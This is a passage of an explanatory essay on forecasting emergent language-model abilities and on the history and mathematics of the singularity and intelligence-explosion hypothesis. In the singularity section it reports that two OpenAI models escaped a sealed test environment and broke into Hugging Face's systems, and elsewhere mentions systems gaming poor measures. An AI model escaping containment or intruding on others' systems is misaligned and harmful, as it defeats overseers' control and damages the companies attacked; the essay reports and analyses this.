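On this scale, going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, so rare successes in small models are very informative. OpenAI registered the forecast before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one the company chose to plot, and nearly as accurate for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

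This is good evidence that a smooth measure can predict a useful score over a huge range of compute. But the method only works on problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts. So OpenAI forecast how an existing ability would grow, and the 15 problems it set aside were the ones most likely to show the emergence of an ability that the small models lacked. The forecast is also a single success, and outsiders can't repeat it because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

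*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applied the same kind of law to the GSM8K maths problems. A version that treated parameters and tokens separately fitted the results more closely overall, but its error was comparatively large for the model with the most compute, where accuracy matters most for forecasting.

### Probability on the wrong answers

A year after calling emergent abilities a mirage, Schaeffer and Koyejo tried to explain why test scores were still so hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), they and their coauthors studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they went step by step through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score, checking how closely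 each result tracked training compute.

For about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. Dividing the probability of the right answer by the total for all the options reduced that share to about 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong reduced it further.

Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It gets the question right if it gives the other three 0.2 each, but wrong if it gives one of them 0.6. Forecasting the right option's probability is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The forecast errors don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift in probability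 between two wrong options matters only if either was close to overtaking the right one.

This result complicates the argument of the 2023 mirage paper, because a smooth score is evidently not always predictable. That paper used the Brier score to turn jumps into smooth curves, but here the Brier score did almost nothing to restore the link with compute, since it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, but for a given probability of the right option, those of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

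### Fine-tuning as an early warning

None of these methods helps much if every existing model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues addressed this case in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They found that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on examples of a particular task) makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples bring it out in weaker models still.

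They took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance when prompted normally, and fine-tuned each on various amounts of data. For each amount, they estimated the pretraining loss at which scores began to climb. They then fitted a curve to these starting points:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

*E* is the loss at which performance starts to climb, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. Extrapolating the curve to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when models will manage the task without fine-tuning. The forecast was tested on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had not been used in the fit.

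Forecasts made from all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were well within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. Snell and colleagues then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It could predict the new ability 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU and 3.9 times ahead on GSM8K. The lead was only 2.3 times on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning.

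These leads are so short that a developer taking a step as large as the 160-fold one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would pass the threshold before training a model close enough for the method to predict it. The criterion for success was also loose. By Kaplan and colleagues' power law, lowering a loss of 2.0 by 0.1 takes almost three times the compute, so a forecast could count as correct while being wrong about the compute by a factor nearly as large as the lead.

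Still, this is the most direct evidence that some abilities can be predicted before they show up in ordinary scores. Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a programming benchmark on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size.

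The method also requires someone to name the ability in advance and collect examples of it for fine-tuning, so researchers can't use it to predict a dangerous skill that nobody has thought of.

### How often the laws fit

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that test scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores changed direction, rose suddenly, were very noisy, showed no trend, or fell as loss improved.

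The trends also depended on details that shouldn't matter much. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had used. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores changed direction as models improved, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. Changing the text used to measure loss could also change which of two training datasets looked better.

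The 28 tasks outside the 39% may still be predictable in principle, and better experiments would presumably find trends in some of them. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one group's results because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared in the other group's wider range.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, make the strongest case that new abilities can be predicted from smaller models. These researchers at Apple ran 130 experiments, training models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted a power law directly from compute to the logarithm of accuracy, adjusted for guessing, without predicting the loss first. Across twelve benchmarks, their forecasts were off by an average of two percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute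 as any in the fit. The forecasts were least accurate on GSM8K, where they were off by 5.6 points.

Bhagia and colleagues had also tried predicting accuracy in one step, and missed by more than 30 points on average. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups used different formulas and Bhagia and colleagues' target models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as their largest small model. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their law only to models that scored at least five points above chance. The law can therefore predict how quickly a model will improve at a task it has begun to learn, but it is little help in predicting when the model will begin.

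### Better small experiments and better tests

Even loss is harder to forecast from small models than the smooth curves suggest. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, traced much of the difficulty to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations a law appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were much less sensitive to their settings.

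Careful tuning made it possible to predict the loss of a model about eight times larger. When the researchers extrapolated further, small errors grew quickly. They repeated the fit with fresh samples of training runs, and the curves were close together near the data but gave widely different values for the loss that models would eventually approach. This uncertainty affected a comparison of two transformer designs, where which design was predicted to have the lower loss at large scale depended on whether the researchers assumed that both would approach the same final loss.

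Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. A developer can therefore choose the better design by comparing losses, without forecasting any particular skill. This relationship no longer holds if the training data change, and later reinforcement learning can also give models with equal pretraining loss different abilities.

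A group at Stanford and UCLA, which included Schaeffer and Koyejo, instead tried to improve the tests. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, borrowed a method from human exams that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *z* and a steepness *d*:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d(\theta - z)}}, \qquad \theta = a\,\log C + b$$

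Even if ability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the chance of success on a steep question can rise suddenly. With *d* = 5, it rises from 0.7% to 99.3% as a model's ability goes from one point below the question's difficulty to one point above it. Someone who already knew the difficulty could have predicted that jump.

Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of data, and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They estimated the difficulty of each question using models trained on five of the mixtures. For the other 20, they tried to predict from smaller models which mixtures would produce the best scores at 1 billion parameters, asking each checkpoint only 50 questions per benchmark. Their method matched or beat the older approaches on seven benchmarks. On the other three they found no useful trend,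 which they attribute to the questions being too similar in difficulty.

The result most relevant to emergence is that abilities estimated from easy questions predicted how scores on hard questions would rise. But the researchers knew how hard those questions were only because other models had already answered them. Forecasters don't know how difficult a task is when no model can do it yet.

### What can be forecast, and a decisive test

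Developers can forecast pretraining loss well if they tune their small models carefully and keep the data and methods fixed. They can forecast averages over many tasks better than individual scores, since one task's sudden rise has little effect on the average. Gadre and colleagues found a clear trend in average error, although most individual tasks in the same body of results later proved irregular. Forecasts of a single task's score can work once models perform clearly above chance on it.

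Nobody has shown a reliable way to predict when models will gain a particular skill that smaller models lack, except on familiar tests and for models trained with only a few times more compute. Chance limits how well any method could do. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that the same skill appeared at different times, or never, in training runs that differed only in their random seed, so a good forecast would have to give a probability.

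A decisive test would start with perhaps 20 skills on which every existing model scores at chance, including some that small models never manage in thousands of attempts. Before training, forecasters would publish a range for the compute at which each skill will appear, and a predicted score at 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest existing model. The developer would then train models of many closely spaced sizes on the same data, with several random seeds at each size, and publish every result. If each range was given an 80% chance of being right, about 16 of the 20 skills should appear within their ranges. The ranges would also have to be narrower than those of someone who knew only how often skills had appeared in the past.

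If the forecasts succeeded, there would be little reason to call those skills emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, however steeply the scores rose. If the forecasts failed even with data from rare successes, smooth scores and fine-tuning, and the skills appeared at similar model sizes across seeds, the case for real unpredictability would be much stronger than it is now. Training the largest models with several seeds would be extremely expensive, so the first such test will probably have to use much less advanced models.

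## How the singularity hypothesis is stated

The dispute over the singularity is about AI that does the research needed to build better AI. Both sides call the result "the singularity", but writers since the 1950s have used the word for several different claims. Some are about how fast progress will be and others about what people can foresee, so evidence against one may not count against another.

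### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

Later writers usually trace this use of the word "singularity" to an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with the mathematician about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. These changes seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The claim is modest, with no date, cause or mention of thinking machines, although von Neumann had worked on the theory of computing. The words are Ulam's paraphrase, though people often print them as von Neumann's own.

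In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought that someone would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen. He also thought that it would contain vast artificial neural circuits, and today's most capable AI systems do use large artificial neural networks.

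Good's conclusion goes further than his premises. If each machine designs a better one but the gain halves each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine is better than its designer, yet the total gain never exceeds 20 points. An explosion requires the gains to stay large or to arrive faster and faster, and Good gave no rate for either. His definition also requires the machine to beat the best human at everything, so the argument doesn't cover a period in which AI does much of the research but people are still better at the rest.

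### Vinge and the limit of prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, emphasized the limits of what people can know. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science-fiction writers had already met this problem. They used to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but when they extrapolated carefully, they now reached an unknowable future much sooner.

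Vinge defined the singularity by the arrival of intelligence greater than human. It could come from AI, from large computer networks together with their users, from close links between people and computers, or from biology. He thought improving people's abilities with better tools was probably an easier route than building a mind from nothing. He also expected runaway progress, because more intelligent beings could create still more intelligent ones in less time. Von Neumann, by contrast, seemed to Vinge to be thinking of ordinary technological progress.

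Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that thinks in better ways. A dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand subjective years might never produce a human insight. The limit on prediction depends mostly on strong superhumanity, because people can at least imagine what a very fast team of human-like researchers would do.

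Unusually for this literature, Vinge gave dates for the singularity and described a sign that it would never happen. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. If it was never going to happen, he expected hardware improvements to start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

### Kurzweil and accelerating returns

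The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted the singularity by extending historical trends. He argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress accelerates. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually stops producing gains, but then another replaces it. As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth, because the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

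Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. That figure follows if one counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end:

$$10 \times (2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1{,}024) = 20{,}460$$

If the rate rises continuously instead, the total is about 14,800 years, which hardly changes the argument.

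Kurzweil defined the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He said that growth rates would stay finite and that there would be no rupture in the mathematical sense. The change would look like a rupture to people with today's brains, but he expected people to merge with their machines and keep up.

### Three schools that conflict

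In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim:

| School | Advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
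| Event horizon | Vinge | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict that future at all |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Smarter minds can create still smarter ones, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it hits physical limits |

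The core claims support each other, but the strong ones conflict, for example over how much computing speed per dollar would rise in the year after someone builds the first AI smarter than any human. It would roughly double on Kurzweil's curve as it stood in 2001. It would rise far more under the strong version of the intelligence explosion, because the researchers would then think at the speed of transistors. Under the strong version of the event horizon, nobody could predict the increase. Kurzweil's forecast that machine intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than ours by 2099 therefore contradicts both other schools.

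The strong event-horizon claim is probably the weakest of the three. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Predicting Deep Blue's moves requires playing as well as it does, but even a beginner can predict that it will win.

The original texts mix ideas that the table separates. Vinge's paper describes both a runaway and a limit on prediction, and Ulam's sentence combines accelerating change with a horizon.

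### Bostrom's rate equation

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the intelligence explosion an equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

*I* is the system's intelligence and *dI/dt* is how fast it is rising. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes *O* as optimization power, the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and *R* as recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence.

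Taken alone, the equation is close to a definition. Anyone who divides the effort available by the effort that each unit costs will get the number of units gained. Whether there is an explosion depends on how *O* and *R* change as the system improves:

| Optimization power | Recalcitrance | Growth of *I* |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, because people do all the research | Constant | Straight line |
| Proportional to *I*, because the AI does the research | Rises in proportion to *I* | Straight line |
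| Proportional to *I* | Constant | Exponential |
| Proportional to *I* | Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date |

An AI that does all its own research could still improve at a steady pace if each step were sufficiently harder than the last.

Thorstad cites an example from Bostrom in which intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, rises a thousandfold by month 17.9, and goes to infinity at month 18. Almost the same figures follow from three assumptions: recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's intelligence; outside researchers working alone would double *I* every 18 months; and the system adds its own effort, which equals theirs at the start and grows with *I*. The curve goes to infinity in the time the outside researchers alone would have needed for one doubling.

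Bostrom also named different speeds of takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was highly likely.

### Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the case between them

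Suppose that *I* starts at 1 and is rising by 10% a year. If the rate of change is proportional to *I*, growth is exponential:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = 0.1\,I \quad\Rightarrow\quad I = e^{0.1t}$$

The percentage rate never changes, so every doubling takes 6.9 years. If the rate of change is instead proportional to *I* squared, growth is hyperbolic:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = 0.1\,I^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad I = \frac{1}{1 - 0.1t}$$

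Now the percentage rate rises with *I*, from 10% a year when *I* is 1 to 100% a year when *I* is 10. This means 1/*I* falls by exactly 0.1 every year. It starts at 1, so it reaches zero after ten years, when *I* becomes infinite. The first doubling of *I* takes five years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

There is also a case in between, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that researchers have neglected. A slight variation on one of Ord's examples is:

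$$\frac{dI}{dt} = 0.1\,I\,(1 + \ln I) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I = e^{\,e^{0.1t} - 1}$$

Here the percentage growth rate also keeps rising, but only with the logarithm of *I*. *I* eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. Kurzweil's double exponential is a curve of this type, so his singularity doesn't require *I* to become infinite.

| Year | Exponential | In between | Hyperbolic |
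|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 5.6 | Diverges |
| 20 | 7.4 | 595 | – |
| 30 | 20 | 190 million | – |

After five years the three curves are still close together, and with noisy measurements it would be hard to tell which one a technology was following.

Economists usually write the rate of change of *I* as a constant *k* times *I<sup>m</sup>*. Growth is exponential when *m* is 1, and any larger value produces a singularity, though it can be far off if *m* is only slightly above 1. Starting from *I* = 1, the curve diverges after 1/(*k*(*m* − 1)) years. With *k* = 0.1, that is year 10 when *m* is 2 and year 1,000 when *m* is 1.01.

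All these equations assume that *I* improves continuously. In practice, developers build one system, use it to help build the next, and so on. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, even one second, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so *I* stays finite however much each generation improves on the last.

A strict singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If they are 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If they are 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, a million generations take about 14 years, and infinitely many would never be complete. The size of the gains matters little. In the first case, *I* would become infinite after two years even if each generation added the same fixed amount. Ord expects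 faster-than-exponential growth to stay finite because very short generation times are implausible.

### What a model that reaches infinity can still tell us

No physical quantity can grow to infinity, because the matter and energy within reach are limited and even an optimal chip can do only so much with them. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the infinities in these models. He finds it plausible that exponential growth at human speed would give way to faster-than-exponential growth as AI took over the research. Once generation times stopped shrinking, growth would become exponential again, but much faster than before, and then level off near some ceiling.

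The hyperbola's usefulness depends on where it fails. If growth in the example above stopped abruptly at *I* = 1,000, it would stop less than four days before the curve goes to infinity, and the curve would have been right about almost everything that mattered. If growth stopped at *I* = 3, in year 6.7, a forecaster who trusted the curve would have been badly wrong.

World population is an example of early failure. Thorstad describes a well-known 1960 model in which population reaches infinity by 2026. Population did grow exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century. It is now a little over 8 billion, and the UN projection Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

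Used carefully, a hyperbolic model can explain why progress is speeding up, and it gives a date by which some other process must have taken over. But past data cannot confirm that a singularity is coming. For example, if a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity.

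Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the measure. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithms of playing strength, so the same progress in chess programs is roughly linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither description is obviously the right one. However, taking logarithms can't remove a true singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

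Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. A system that fails at one task in ten averages ten tasks per failure. One that fails at one in a hundred averages a hundred, and one that never fails has an infinite score. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but the model might still learn slowly or lack originality.

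### The hypothesis that Thorstad attacks

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gives the most careful statement of the hypothesis, to argue against it. According to Thorstad, anyone proposing a singularity hypothesis has to name a quantity and claim that its growth will accelerate and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version Thorstad attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents that improve themselves. It is supposed to grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until the agents are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and humanity's fate depends on them.

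Thorstad distinguishes two senses of "accelerating" growth. Going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 3 in absolute terms, but the same as going from 2 to 4 in relative terms. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, while hyperbolic growth accelerates in both. Exponential growth may also be far too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20 years. Thorstad notes that most writers on the subject therefore have faster growth in mind.

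The hypothesis fails if any one of its parts is false. Suppose that AI sped up AI research until ten years of progress took one year, and that the pace then stopped rising. Many people would call that an intelligence explosion, but it might not meet Thorstad's definition. Ord thinks a tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers. A good argument against sustained hyperbolic growth is therefore not necessarily an argument against a short burst of very fast progress. Thorstad agrees that some weaker economic claims about AI and growth deserve serious consideration.

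### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and predicted that it would be hugely positive for the world. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

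Riemer and Peter (2026) argue in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that Altman is wrong. They take their definition of the singularity from Vinge, who describes machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence and beginning to improve itself so rapidly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. They argue that current systems neither exceed human intelligence nor improve themselves. A model's weights are fixed once training ends, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. To make a model smarter, developers need another training run, with tens of thousands of chips and data that people have selected. They also reject the comparison with human intelligence, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

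Altman didn't define "singularity" in his remark. He most likely meant that people are now in a period of rapid change, or that an intelligence explosion has begun. The first reading is close to Kurzweil's description of the singularity as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". Altman can't have meant a strict singularity, since nothing has become infinite. His remark doesn't fit the strong event-horizon claim either, because someone who thinks the future is unpredictable can't also predict that it will be hugely positive.

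Riemer and Peter's definition is closer to Good's explosion than to Vinge's full account. Vinge also expected a runaway, but he allowed for superhuman intelligence that arises from people working closely with computers, which their definition leaves out. Their point about fixed weights is weaker than it looks, because Good's machine designs a better machine rather than rewriting itself, and a model with fixed weights could do that by designing and training its successor. Good's definition also doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would meet it however those activities were weighted. By that standard, their examples of what AI does badly count strongly against Altman, since Good's machine has no such gaps.

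Their best argument against the claim that an explosion is already under way is that people still start and direct the work. They accept that models write code and generate training data that help improve AI systems, so they and Altman may agree that a feedback loop exists. The two sides differ over how much of that loop still depends on people.

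## The case for an intelligence explosion

Riemer and Peter's best argument against Altman was that people still start and direct AI research. Those who expect an intelligence explosion think this dependence is temporary, and that progress will speed up enormously once it ends. Good originally argued that a machine better than people at everything would design even better machines. He didn't explain why the improvements should stay large, but later writers have tried to.

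### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers turned Good's idea into a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Slightly simplified, its premises are:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. Within decades of that, there will be superintelligence, meaning AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

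Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. For example, a war might destroy the laboratories, governments might ban the work, or the machines might not want successors. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was a more serious obstacle than a lack of ability. This qualification makes the argument easier to defend but less useful for forecasting. If AI companies ran out of electricity, there would be no explosion, but Chalmers could count the shortage as a defeater and keep all three premises.

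Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers could eventually copy, and that if evolution could produce human intelligence without planning, engineers should manage it too. The second premise depends on people building human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Training larger language models is an extendible method, although scaling laws show that each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last. Having children is not, because parents can't get a cleverer child by refining the procedure.

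The argument depends most on its third premise, which turns one improvement into a long series. That premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if each gain were half the previous one, intelligence would level off close to where it began.

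Chalmers accepts that this thesis is probably the best target for critics. He replies that small differences between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person of his time invented nothing comparable. The example is suggestive, but we remember Turing because his work succeeded, and he built on results that other people had already found.

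It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means, but Chalmers points out that the argument needs only one ability that makes a system proportionately better at building systems with more of that ability, as long as other important abilities tend to rise with it. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate, and economists are now trying to measure whether its returns are high enough to sustain acceleration.

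Even if all three premises are true, the gains could come slowly. If each generation took a year, the hundredfold gain above would take about half a century. Chalmers therefore gives a separate argument for a "speed explosion", in which AI designs faster computers, runs on them, and finishes the next design sooner.

### From apes to humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that a modest change in a mind can have enormous effects. His main evidence is the human brain, which has roughly three times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a broadly similar layout. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, and whether chimpanzees survive now depends largely on what humans decide. An AI might likewise go from seeming unimpressive to far more powerful than people after a fairly small improvement.

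In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky also uses this history to argue against the idea that intelligence becomes ever harder to improve. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Both steps relied on the same slow process of mutation and selection, whereas an AI that did AI research would be improving the process itself.

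Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Natural selection favoured apes that survived and reproduced, which had very little to do with building technology or accumulating knowledge. Apes were therefore probably much worse at these things than their brain size allowed. When selection began to favour such abilities in our ancestors, small changes brought large gains. AI developers select for useful abilities all the time, so they should find the easy improvements early and in small steps. On this view, the evolutionary record is weak evidence about how suddenly a deliberately optimised system will improve.

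GPT-3's sudden improvement at adding numbers fits this reply, because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text and nobody had targeted arithmetic. But it also suggests a possible answer to Christiano. Developers can optimise only for what they measure, so an ability that good research depends on could still appear suddenly if their tests miss it. This answer is weaker now that the leading companies are openly trying to automate AI research.

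It is also unclear how much of human power comes from the brain. *Homo sapiens* is around 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people had no farms, writing or metal tools. The main change since then has been in the knowledge people accumulated and passed on. If the crucial threshold was the ability to learn from other people's discoveries, language models may already have passed it, since they train on a large part of what people have written.

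The comparison between humans and apes is still good evidence that a modest change in a mind can greatly change what it can do. It is weaker evidence that AI will advance suddenly, and it isn't evidence of a feedback loop, because apes didn't work on improving ape brains.

### Mathematics as a preview

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a similar argument from much more recent evidence. In about three years, leading models went from struggling to add numbers reliably to solving famous open problems. The last row of the table comes from Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026), and the other rows come from Patel.

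| Date | What leading models could do in mathematics |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Could not reliably add four-digit numbers |
| 2024 | Solved hardly any problems in a high-school competition |
| 2025 | Won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Earlier in 2026 | Solved open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though perhaps ones that few people had tried |
| Around October 2026 | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours |
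| November 2026 | Helped an Anthropic mathematician produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The step from mathematics to AI research depends on results being easy to check. In mathematics, a model can try a huge number of approaches and find out which work. AI research offers similar feedback, since code either runs or fails and the loss on unseen text goes up or down. Patel also thinks much of AI research consists of persistently combining existing ideas, which current models do very well. For example, many researchers had identified the benefits of attention before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher,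 believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

Toby Ord objects that although AI is starting to automate proof, it has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel makes the good point that this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians mostly want to understand something, so the proof of an obscure conjecture may be worth little in itself, but an AI company will use a training method that works even if nobody understands why.

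Cindy Wu raises a harder objection, which is that somebody has to define a measure before AI can improve on it. A system that optimises a poor measure will learn to game it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel suggests several measures that would be difficult to game, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel also argues that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, for example, but it also proved good at generating images.

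Wu also doubts that AI will simply automate the production of training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expert knowledge of other fields, which makes it easier to automate. But public datasets may not be typical of what companies use, particularly for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

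The analogy is probably weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, and a correct proof stays correct. To check a new training method, someone has to train a model with it, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Lourie and colleagues found that even forecasting a larger model's loss from small ones takes very extensive tuning. Easy checking also makes failed attempts harmless. If a model solves one conjecture in a hundred, mathematicians can keep the proof and ignore the other 99 attempts, but an AI company can test 100 training methods this way only if it can afford 100 training runs.

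The record in mathematics therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Patel's. In a field where results can be checked, AI can go from poor to better than the best humans within a few years, and parts of AI research are checkable enough for this to happen there too. But those gains came while people still led AI research, so we can't infer from them how much faster progress would become once AI led it.

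### Millions of copies

An explosion might not require AI that is smarter than people. If one AI system could match a good human researcher, a company could run as many copies as its computers allowed. The *Situational Awareness* chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* argued that hundreds of millions of such copies would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

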